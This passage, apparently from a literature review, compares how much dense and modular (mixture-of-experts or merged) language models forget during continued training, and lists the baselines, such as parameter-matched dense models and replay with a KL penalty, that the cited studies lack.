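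*CapTrack* fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on legal and medical data and found no consistent link between size and forgetting. Only one of the seven, Qwen3-Next, is a mixture of experts, and it is also the largest, so the results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. After legal training, Qwen3-Next's scores on academic knowledge and instruction following rose slightly, but its performance on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%.

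### Controls that are still missing

None of these studies trains a dense model with as many weights as the modular model stores and then measures how much both forget. The DEMix table comes closest, but it compares how well the models learned their first eight domains, not how much they later forgot. Adding a 2-billion-weight dense model to the experiment by Thérien and colleagues would fill this gap. Riemer and colleagues left mixture-of-experts models out of their experiments so that the router wouldn't confound the results.

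Shi and colleagues also didn't compare their merged models with dense ones that use the same compute per token, and neither did Morrison and colleagues. That would take a dense model of about 20 billion weights for FlexOlmo and 24 billion for BAR, each trained on the same data as the merged model. Such models are expensive to train, but without them we don't know how much of the merged models' quality comes from having separate experts and how much from using three times as many weights.

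BAR's sequential baseline, a dense model trained on the four domains in turn, also lacks continued pretraining. A fairer version would include that stage for each new domain, with some replayed general text. It would show how much a dense model forgets when it learns as much as BAR's experts did.

The most useful missing baseline may be a dense model that combines the low-compute protections against forgetting (a tuned learning rate, replay and a KL penalty) while training on tens of billions of tokens of new text. Signe Talla and colleagues tried four learning rates, and Zhou and colleagues trained their dense and modular models on the same text from the old domain, but neither group added a KL penalty. Riemer and colleagues combined the penalty with replay, but only on 1,000 examples per task.
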